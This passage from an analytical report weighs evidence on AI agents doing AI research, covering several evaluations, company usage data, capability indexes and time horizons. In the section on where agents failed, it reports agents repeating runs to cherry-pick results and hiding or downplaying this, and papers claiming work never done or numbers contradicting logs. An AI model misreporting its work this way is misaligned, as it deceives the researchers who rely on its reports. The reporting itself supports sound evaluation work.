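On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol matched 35% of SDPO's gain over the older method. If the older method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, that would be a score of 53.5. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from repeating runs until one turned out well. When the evaluators compared results at similar training times and left out the repeats, its share fell to 15%, or 51.5 on the same scale. The 15% is the better headline figure because anyone using the method would need the extra training time. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

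Scientists can also write down in advance what a good answer must contain. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for *Into the Unknown*, which has 15 open problems from ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories. The agent gets a scientist's paper with its code and data, a direction for follow-up work, and the conditions that the new paper must meet. In one problem, it must determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. Only three of the problems are about machine learning, so this is indirect evidence on AI R&D, but running computational experiments and writing them up is much the same work in plasma physics as in machine learning.

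### Where the agents failed

The agents in the shadow evaluations had little trouble with engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents, and they needed technical help with only one bug, which was in OpenClaw. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. These runs could have scored well on a benchmark that tested only engineering.

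The agents' research judgement was much worse. The agent on the persona question planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two, and settled on its approach after five hours. The other agent dropped each of its ideas after a small experiment failed, then wrote a paper claiming that the whole approach doesn't work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and ended with their least interesting one, because they tested ideas too weakly and gave them up too soon.

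Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not change the data or the method, even though one had spent only about a third of its model budget and the other about 40%. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

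Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. Testing the reviewer on some good papers would settle whether it can tell weak research from good. If it can, AI systems may already be able to recognise weak research before they can produce good research, and developers could use the reviewer's verdicts to train systems that do better research.

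While Epoch AI was finishing its study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. In another experiment, the evaluators gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. No model matched the original result, so Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them.

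How honestly agents reported their work varied across the tests. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In InnovationEval, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. In its log, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own logs.

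Incentives may explain part of the difference. Repeating runs until one looks good helps much more when the work is graded by a numerical score than when an expert will read the whole paper. Whatever the cause, evaluators have to read the logs as well as the write-up to grade open-ended research, which makes these tests slow and expensive.

### How much weight the tests can bear

The shadow evaluations consist of only five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. The repeat showed nearly all of the same failures, so OpenClaw is unlikely to be their main cause. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, either of which could have made them harsher. This would be a serious problem if the scores had been close to the acceptance line, but the objections are specific, the agents'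 own AI reviewer shared many of them, and the page counts are easy to check. The two rejections look reliable, but they don't show how often an agent would succeed on other questions.

InnovationEval depends on a single method. This kind of test also goes out of date quickly, because some new models had probably seen the answer before the evaluators published their results. The evaluators can use a new paper each time, but its method may be easier or harder to match, so a change in score could reflect the paper instead of the model.

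*Into the Unknown* contains more problems, but its weakness is that GPT-6 Astra, one of the agents tested, also graded the papers. Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four and the other agents on none. A second judge needs to check that ranking. The overall result is more reliable, because bias toward its own papers could not have caused them to fail. However, a paper that misses one condition counts the same as one that misses all of them, so a score of zero doesn't show how close the agents were to passing.

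Even if it were certain that agents fail at open-ended research, it would be unclear how much this matters. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on such research and how much consists of raising well-specified scores. On the blog AI as Normal Technology, they call their findings tentative and expect that work on measurable targets could speed up narrow tasks, such as improving efficiency, without leading to explosive progress. The fixed-target benchmarks, on which agents have improved much faster, deserve more weight if AI companies can turn most of their research into measurable targets.

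### Single requests from real projects

Researchers often ask an agent for one step in a project that is already under way, such as repairing a script or adding a table to a paper. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built *ARE-bench* from requests like these. They recruited researchers, collected records of their work with AI agents, and turned 75 requests into tasks. The agent gets the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project's files as they stood when the request was made, including old drafts and failed attempts.

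One task is to repair a failed training run. Agents got the training going again in two attempts. One attempt passed all 20 checklist items, while the other passed 16 because the agent had also changed parts of the method that the project's reference paper required. If the evaluators had only checked whether training resumed, both attempts would have scored the same, and the researcher might have spent weeks on results from the wrong method.

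An agent passes a task only if it passes every item on the checklist. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66.2% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%. The other five models each passed less than 40%. One of them was Qwen3.8-Max, whose developer reports a score of 93.0% on the code-only version of PaperBench. Qwen3.8-Max's two scores aren't directly comparable, because PaperBench gives partial credit.

The all-or-nothing rule makes small differences look large. *ARE-bench* has about 16 checklist items per task. If an agent passes each item with probability *q*, and the items are independent, it passes the whole task with probability *q*¹⁶. An agent that gets 97% of items right would then pass 61% of tasks, and one that gets 93% right would pass 31%. The real results follow this pattern, with the best and worst models 13.1 points apart on single items and 40.4 points apart on whole tasks. The whole-task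 score is more useful to someone who wants to use the agent's work without checking it, while the item score is a better measure of how close a failed attempt came.

Lin and colleagues also tested how much the project's history matters. When the checklist covered only the requested files and general good practice, three of the models each passed about 69% of tasks. When it also covered earlier decisions and existing files, they passed between 28.4% and 40.0%. Some of that fall is inevitable because a longer checklist gives an agent more ways to fail. The differences between models are better evidence that working within a project is a separate skill. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 were less than half a percentage point apart on the shorter checklist and more than 11 points apart on the full one.

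Lin and colleagues kept only requests of medium or high difficulty whose outcome a grader could check from the record, so none of these figures is a success rate for everyday research. Leaving out easy requests lowers the scores. The selection also removes requests with no checkable outcome, which call for some of the judgement that shadow evaluations are meant to test.

### OpenAI's records of real work

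AI companies have many more real tasks to study than any outside evaluator. The November 2026 instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The averages cover very different kinds of work. The table adds figures that two news reports took from the same OpenAI study: *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Its rows come from more than one breakdown, so the categories may overlap.

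| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

An AI agent did at least some of the grading. OpenAI explained in the September instalment that an "agentic classifier" had judged whether the coding agents succeeded, and that the company sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. For example, if 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear, the reported success rate is 30 / 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. If the November figures follow the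 same rule, readers need to know how many tasks the company left out.

Readers also need to know what counts as success. OpenAI wrote in September that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report describes agents completing tasks on their own. Combining figures from the two reports into one trend could make a change of definition look like progress, or hide some real progress.

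The researchers selected the tasks by deciding what to delegate. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The company warned that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

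The rates in the table show how large that effect could be. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of task, and a quarter of the tasks are monitoring training runs while the rest are launching them. The overall success rate is

0.25 × 79% + 0.75 × 35% = 46%

If monitoring later makes up half of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 57%, even though the agents are no better at either job. A changing mix can also hide progress, because researchers may trust better agents with harder work, which lowers the average. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore overstate or understate the real improvement. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the monthly rate for each kind of task, along with an average weighted by the March mix of tasks, although monitoring runs might still be harder in October than in March.

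Records of how much people use agents are easier to collect but are weaker evidence of capability. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. Heavy use shows that researchers find the agents worth running when the company pays, but not how often the agents succeed. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that the company also had far more computing power than in 2025.

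Asking researchers where their ideas came from gives the most direct evidence on open-ended research. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights, and another said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

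This evidence is weak because it depends on employees' memories and on what each of them counts as an idea, and they may have reasons to overstate or understate Codex's contribution. It is consistent with the shadow evaluations, in which agents proposed sensible hypotheses but handled them badly. Such an agent could be valuable to a researcher who knows which suggestions to follow up, but it would still fail when left alone for six days.

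### Google's data and Anthropic's index

Google has also released data on how AI performs in the company's own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues from the Google and OpenAI data that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. Google's figures need the same checks as OpenAI's, starting with who judged success and which tasks employees chose to delegate. If the two companies count different kinds of work, a higher success rate at one doesn't mean its models are better.

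Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the percentage of the company's AI R&D that Claude "leads" under human supervision, instead of a success rate. The figure was below 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a bias they share with the system under review could affect the result. A sample of the same work rated by people outside the company would help show whether it does. Naam made little use of Anthropic's data because the company had released less detail than OpenAI.

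A jump from 1% to 26% could happen in several ways because the index depends on a threshold. If Claude already did large pieces of a task under close direction and now needs only a general request, the whole task may start to count. If Claude goes from doing none of a task to doing half of it, the index may not change. A fast rise can therefore follow a period of steady improvement that didn't show up in the index.

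The share of work that Claude leads can also rise because the mix of work changes. Suppose a team does 100 hours of work, of which Claude leads 10. Because Claude is cheap to run, the team adds 22 hours of routine monitoring, led by Claude, that nobody would have done before. Claude's share rises from 10% to 26% (32 of 122 hours), but people still do the same 90 hours, so Claude has taken over none of their work. Anyone using such an index therefore needs the total amount of work and a breakdown by kind of task, as well as the share.

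## Single scales built from many tests: capability indexes and time horizons

A 52× speed-up, a replication score of 21% and a Kaggle medal have no common unit, so nobody can average them or use them to rank systems tested on different benchmarks. Researchers have two main ways of putting such results on one scale. A capability index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each system's ability from the scores. A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it. The best-known examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons.

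Neither scale measures only AI R&D capability. Epoch AI builds its index from 41 benchmarks and describes it as a scale of general capability. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the underlying data comes from coding and mathematics. METR's tasks are closer to AI research because they centre on software engineering and include some from RE-Bench.

### The case for one figure

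A single benchmark score is a noisy measurement. If a system has an even chance of solving each task on a 100-task benchmark, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so two equally able systems could easily score 47% and 54%. Averaging nine such benchmarks cuts the error to 1.7 points if the errors are independent. A scaffold that helps on all nine would still distort the average.

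Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's estimate, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can't be compared on any single test. The old model scores close to zero on new tests, and the new model scores close to the maximum on old ones. An index can place both on one scale by using the scores of models released in between.

Missing results can also make a simple average misleading. Suppose system A scores 90% on an easy test and its developer never runs the hard one, while system B scores 95% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one. B has the lower average (62.5% against 90%), although it did better on the only test run on both. An index corrects for this by estimating how hard each test is.

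Once these problems are under control, long-term trends can be measured. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested for acceleration more carefully by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. No individual benchmark covers a long enough period for this test.

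### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are empty. In the basic form of the index, the expected score of system *m* on benchmark *b* is

σ(*a_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))

Here *C_m* is the system's ability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a_b* is its slope. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is σ(0), or 50%. It rises to 73% at σ(1) and 88% at σ(2).

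The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability. The table gives expected scores on two invented benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 150.

| System's ability | Expected score, slope 0.1 | Expected score, slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 12% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 73% | 88% |
| 170 | 88% | 98% |
| 190 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A benchmark with a steep curve separates systems sharply within a narrow range of ability and then saturates quickly, while one with a shallow curve, as Epoch AI points out, remains useful over a wider range. Both stop being useful near the top. On the steeper benchmark, an increase in ability from 170 to 190 changes the score by less than 2 percentage points, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

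A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values whose predicted scores best match the observed ones. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, with an ECI of 142 and scores of 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. The index fits both scores using a single ability for the model and a separate difficulty for each benchmark.

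The method can compare systems that share no tests. Suppose, for example, that every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. On test 1, System X scores 50% and System Y scores 88%, which puts Y 20 points above X on the common scale. On test 2, Y scores 50% and System Z scores 73%, which puts Z 10 points above Y. Z is therefore 30 points above X.

That result depends heavily on Y. If Y's developer had trained it on material similar to test 1, and Y would have scored 73% without that training, the true gap between X and Z would be 20 points. In the real table, many models link most pairs of benchmarks, so one odd result has less effect. But a bias that affects a whole generation of models would not cancel out. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, calls it just an early attempt at combining benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the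 work and took part in it.

### What the points mean

The fit leaves the scale's zero point and unit arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose two fixed points, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

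One point on the scale is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (medium). Zero has no meaning, so a system at 160 is not "twice as capable" as one at 80. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* in November. That is 24 points above GPT-5 (medium), slightly more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scale does not measure how much more research Claude Fable 5.2 can do than GPT-5.

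The ECI also describes models rather than the systems that tests score. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) explains that Epoch AI publishes one value per model, using the model's best score on each benchmark. Those scores may come from different levels of reasoning effort, so perhaps no single setup could achieve them all. Someone deciding which system to deploy needs scores from the setup they intend to use.

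### The November 2026 revision

Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparison between models. A Bayesian fit draws thousands of sets of values for the abilities, difficulties and slopes, each consistent with the observed scores, instead of finding one best value for each.

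Comparing two models directly matters because their separate uncertainty ranges can overlap even when one model is very likely ahead. Suppose model A's range is 160 to 168 and model B's is 157 to 165. If both models took mostly the same benchmarks, much of the uncertainty is about how hard those benchmarks are, and that moves both models up or down together. A could still come out ahead of B in 95% of the draws, a percentage that a Bayesian fit gives directly.

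Barry's new method has trouble with perfect scores. It uses a Beta distribution to describe how observed scores scatter around the expected ones, and a Beta distribution doesn't handle a score of exactly 100% well, so the modeler has to trim perfect scores to a slightly lower value. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of value affects the index. This is probably because the logistic curve is nearly flat close to 100%, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% corresponds to an ability 46 points above the difficulty, while 99.9% corresponds to 69 points. A system's other scores limit the effect, but it could matter more as the leading systems get more perfect scores.

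### Two profiles with the same ability

Suppose there are three benchmarks, one each for writing training code, running experiments and interpreting results. A specialist system scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on them, and an all-rounder scores 0.5 on each. If the benchmarks have the same number of tasks and the same slope, an index gives both systems the same ability score.

The proof is short. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting such a model, picks the ability *C* that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. With *n* tasks per benchmark, an observed score of *s_b* and a predicted score of *p_b* = σ(*a*(*C* − *D_b*)), the quantity to maximise is

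*n* Σ [*s_b* ln *p_b* + (1 − *s_b*) ln(1 − *p_b*)]

Its derivative with respect to *C* is

*n a* Σ (*s_b* − *p_b*)

This equals zero when the predicted and observed scores have the same total. Both systems have an observed total of 1.5. Since the predicted total rises steadily with *C*, only one ability fits that total, so both systems get the same estimate. If all three benchmarks have a difficulty of 150, that estimate is 150.

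If the slopes differ, the fit instead matches a weighted total, with each score weighted by its benchmark's slope. The two systems would then usually get different ability estimates. The weights still wouldn't reflect what matters for research, because a steep slope means only that a benchmark sharply separates weak systems from strong ones. A benchmark for a minor research skill could have more influence than one for a skill that is a bottleneck in every project.

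Publishing the predicted and observed benchmark scores alongside the index would make the lost information easy to recover. When all three benchmarks have a difficulty of 150, the predicted scores match the all-rounder's exactly but miss the specialist's by 40 percentage points on two of the three, so a reader could tell which kind of system the index describes.

### How a time horizon works

METR measures difficulty in human time. People first attempt each task, and METR records how long it takes them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times. A logistic curve fitted to the results gives the chance of success for a task of any length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

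σ(*β* (log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how fast success falls with each doubling of task length. This is the same equation as in the index, with log *H* as the system's ability and log *t* as the task's difficulty. The difference is that METR measures the difficulty with a stopwatch instead of estimating it from AI scores.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve, with *β* at about 0.41:

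| Time a person needs | Opus 4.5's chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person. A horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean that the agent worked for that long, or that it can do half of every five-hour task. The curve of success rate against task length is shallow, and the 50% horizon is more than ten times the 80% horizon. A company that needs a reliable agent should therefore look at a different point on the curve than one that can cheaply check and discard failures.

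A model can set a record time horizon at one success rate but not at another. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon on record at the time, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as for older models. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted a similar pattern for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, which was slightly above the trend at 50% and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. Anyone who claims that progress is speeding up on this measure should report both horizons.

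The main advantage of the time horizon is that it is measured in hours, which people understand. But using it requires assuming that difficulty for AI rises regularly with the time a task takes a person. Copying 5,000 figures by hand and finding one subtle error in a proof might each take a person eight hours, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally difficult for an agent.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

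To find where a system's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the system usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Its suite has almost no tasks left that the leading systems usually fail. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The longest task in the suite takes a person 30 hours, according to Todd, so more than half of that interval is beyond the range METR had tested.

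The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee concluded that the interval was too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

Harder tasks would help, but timing five experts on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work and adds only one point to the curve. Lee also sees a deeper problem in that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, which often depends on other people and has no agreed test of success. Adding long but tidy tasks would make the horizon more precise without showing how a system handles untidy ones.

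### Whether one dimension is enough

Both scales assume that a system has one ability, and some evidence supports this. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. In spring 2026, Todd used a similar relationship, based on Anthropic's own version of the index, to predict an 80% horizon of about 6 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's chart later showed about 4 hours. At five points per doubling, that error is only about three points on Epoch's scale, which is small for a prediction of one measure from another.

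Krsteski and colleagues made a broader comparison using Messier, their collection of test results from 30 benchmarks and 745 agents (each pairing of model and scaffold counts as one agent). They derived capability scores from it and compared the resulting ranking with Epoch's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84, where 1 means identical order.

That is close agreement overall, but the indexes could still put different systems first. Suppose two indexes rank ten systems, and the second moves the top system down to fourth place and the fifth to eighth, and swaps the last two. The correlation between the rankings would still be 0.84. An index that reliably separates strong systems from weak ones may therefore not reliably rank the leading three.

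The data behind the comparison is also sparse. Messier contains 923,158 records, but they cover only 1,063 of the 22,350 possible pairings of agent and benchmark. The average agent appears on 1.4 benchmarks, and ten of the 30 benchmarks have results for only five agents each. Grouping the agents by model gives more overlap between benchmarks but mixes results from different scaffolds.

A bigger problem with all such correlations is that newer systems are better at nearly everything. Suppose two skills each improve by 14 points a year, and systems released at the same time differ by a standard deviation of 3 points on each skill, with no correlation between those differences. Across systems released evenly over two years, the two skills would still have a correlation of about 0.88. Scores can therefore correlate strongly over several years even if they don't correlate at all among the systems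 a buyer or regulator is comparing today. Researchers could test this by correlating scores only among systems released within a few months of each other.

Other analyses have found more than one dimension. Epoch AI gave one of its own studies the title *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, after a second pattern in the scores associated with Anthropic's models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, goes further and gives each system four abilities. The expected score becomes

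*g_b* + (1 − *g_b*) σ(*a_b1 C_m1* + *a_b2 C_m2* + *a_b3 C_m3* + *a_b4 C_m4* − *D_b*)

where *g_b* is the score a system would get by guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. Each benchmark has its own mix of slopes, so one may depend mostly on scientific knowledge and another on carrying out long tasks. The four axes that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests.

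The differences between the axes matter for AI R&D because research needs both scientific knowledge and agentic work. In August 2026 the leading models were above every group of human experts on scientific knowledge, but had only just reached the level of a skilled generalist on agentic work. An AI research group that saw only the combined figure could easily overestimate how well a model would carry out a long project.

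The version with four axes predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one. However, the data covered both people and AI models, and included puzzles that most people find easy and models find hard. A single axis was bound to do badly on that data, so the result is stronger evidence for a difference in profile between people and AI models than for differences among AI models. The number of axes is also not firmly established, because only 6% of the table was filled in, and the fit produced a single set of axes only after its developers added assumptions about the order of the human groups and about newer models improving on older ones.

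Results on individual tasks reveal more differences between models than benchmark averages do. Krsteski and colleagues cite two 2026 studies on this. Sha and Zhao found roughly five times as many dimensions in results for single items as in results for whole benchmarks. Yang and Wang found that language models with identical overall accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of the questions. Because averaging removes these differences, adding more benchmark averages to an index won't recover them.

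A single scale is good for tracking progress across generations of AI models, but much weaker as a guide to which parts of AI research a particular system can do. Krsteski and colleagues found that even the pace of progress differs by kind of work: function calling is largely saturated, programming has improved fastest, and office workflows remain hardest. Their data also allows separate scores by occupation or kind of task, which would suit an assessment of AI R&D better than one general score.

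### Hours on a benchmark and hours at work

Naam objects that time horizons measured on benchmarks don't carry over to real work. He calculated 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google from data the companies released on their own use of AI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Epoch's index would predict time horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

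Those ratios imply predicted horizons of roughly 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's. Both predictions extrapolate the relationship between ECI scores and time horizons beyond METR's chart, which reaches only about 4 hours at 80%. Part of the gap could therefore be extrapolation error, although even 4 hours is 15 times as long as 16 minutes.

Naam acknowledges another explanation for the gaps. METR's task lengths are the times a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who knows the codebase may be up to ten times as fast. If a company estimates task lengths for its own experts, a 10-minute task in its records could be a 100-minute task on METR's scale. Correcting by the full factor of ten would shrink the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the real correction is probably smaller.

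Unclear requests can also greatly reduce an 80% horizon. If one request in ten were impossible to satisfy, regardless of length, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the possible requests to succeed on 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.5, this would lower the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to about 8 minutes, but the 50% horizon only from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 3 hours 17 minutes. If one request in five were impossible, the agent could not reach 80% at any task length. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for such requests at OpenAI. He reports that his conclusions still hold after the adjustment, but the result depends on how many requests he assumes were impossible.

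The tasks are also chosen differently, since benchmark designers keep tasks that a program can score, while employees decide what to hand to an agent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways in which METR has said its tasks differ from real ones: agents don't have to deal with other agents, rarely have to use a limited resource sparingly, and seldom face serious consequences for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. If he means that the measurements are worthless, he goes too far, because they rank models much as other tests do. But the differences he lists are a fair reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a researcher's work.

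Naam's argument about the speed of improvement is harder to answer. Epoch's 14 points a year and Naam's five points per doubling together imply that horizons double about every four months. At that pace, horizons on real tasks would grow 33-fold in just under two years, so a gap of that size would be a delay rather than a limit. But Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. The difference between how long experts and generalists take can't explain the slower growth, because a constant factor shortens every horizon without changing how fast it grows. A steady share of impossible requests wouldn't explain it either, unless the shape of the curve also changed.

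This could be because researchers gave harder requests to better agents. Four months is also a short period for estimating a trend. A company could test these explanations by timing its own staff and outside programmers on a fixed sample of past requests, and running each new model on the same sample. It could then compare the growth in the time horizon on that sample with the growth in METR's for the same models.

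## How the way scores are combined changes the answer

A capability index takes its weights from a statistical fit. Most summary figures are simpler. Someone picks the tests, converts the scores to a common scale, decides how much each test counts, and combines the scores using a rule such as an average. Any of these choices can change which system ranks first.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator compares two systems on two tests. System P makes training code run 8 times as fast and replicates 20% of the papers it attempts. System Q makes the code run twice as fast and replicates 60%. The evaluator averages each system's two scores. If she writes the percentages as 0.2 and 0.6, P gets 4.1 and Q gets 1.3. If she writes them as 20 and 60, P gets 14 and Q gets 31, so the ranking reverses even though the results are the same.

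### Dividing by a reference system

Normalisation is meant to remove this problem. A common method is to divide each score by a reference system's score on the same test, so the units cancel. The evaluator could use either P or Q as the reference.

| Reference | System | Speed-up | Replication | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | Q | 0.25 | 3 | **1.625** |
| Q | P | 4 | 0.33 | **2.17** |
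| Q | Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the ratios of each system's scores to a reference system's scores can make the reference system lose, whichever system is chosen. A ratio can rise without limit when a system is ahead of the reference, but it can't fall below zero when the system is behind, so one large lead outweighs one large deficit.

The geometric mean gives the same ranking with either reference. It is the square root of the product of the two scores, which is √(8 × 0.2) = 1.26 for P and √(2 × 0.6) = 1.10 for Q. P leads by a factor of 1.15 with either reference, because changing the reference divides every system's score on a test by the same number, which changes all the geometric means by the same factor.

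That makes the geometric mean consistent, but not necessarily right. It assumes that equal ratios matter equally, so going from 1% to 2% on replication counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. A team with a hundred papers to replicate would replicate one more after the first improvement and forty more after the second. A score of zero on any benchmark also makes the mean zero. The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. If she uses the failure rates of 80% and 40%, with lower being better, P's lead grows from 1.15 to 1.41.

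### A real normalised score

AIRS-Bench, the set of 20 tasks from machine learning papers, normalises against fixed points on each task instead of a reference system. Lupidi and colleagues define the score of an agent whose raw result is *s* as

(φ(*s*) − φ(*s*_worst)) / (φ(*s*_record) − φ(*s*_worst))

where *s*_worst is the worst result from any run of any agent, *s*_record is the best published result, and

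φ(*s*) = −log₁₀ |*s* − *s*_best possible|

The logarithm measures how far a result is from perfect. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because both cut the remaining error to a tenth.

Suppose a system gets 80% accuracy on a task where the published record is 90% and the worst agent got 50%. The table shows its normalised score before and after the evaluators add an agent that gets only 10%.

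| Worst agent's accuracy | Score without the logarithm | Score with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The system's accuracy is 80% in all four cells, but its normalised score ranges from 0.57 to 0.88, depending on which scale is used and how well an unrelated agent performs.

The worst agent can also change who leads, because a very bad result on a task stretches that task's scale and in effect reduces its weight. Suppose a rival gets 70% on this task, which puts it 0.25 behind the first system when the logarithm is used, but leads by 0.20 on the only other task. The first system has the higher average. Adding the agent that got 10% shrinks the gap on this task to 0.18, so the rival now has the higher average.

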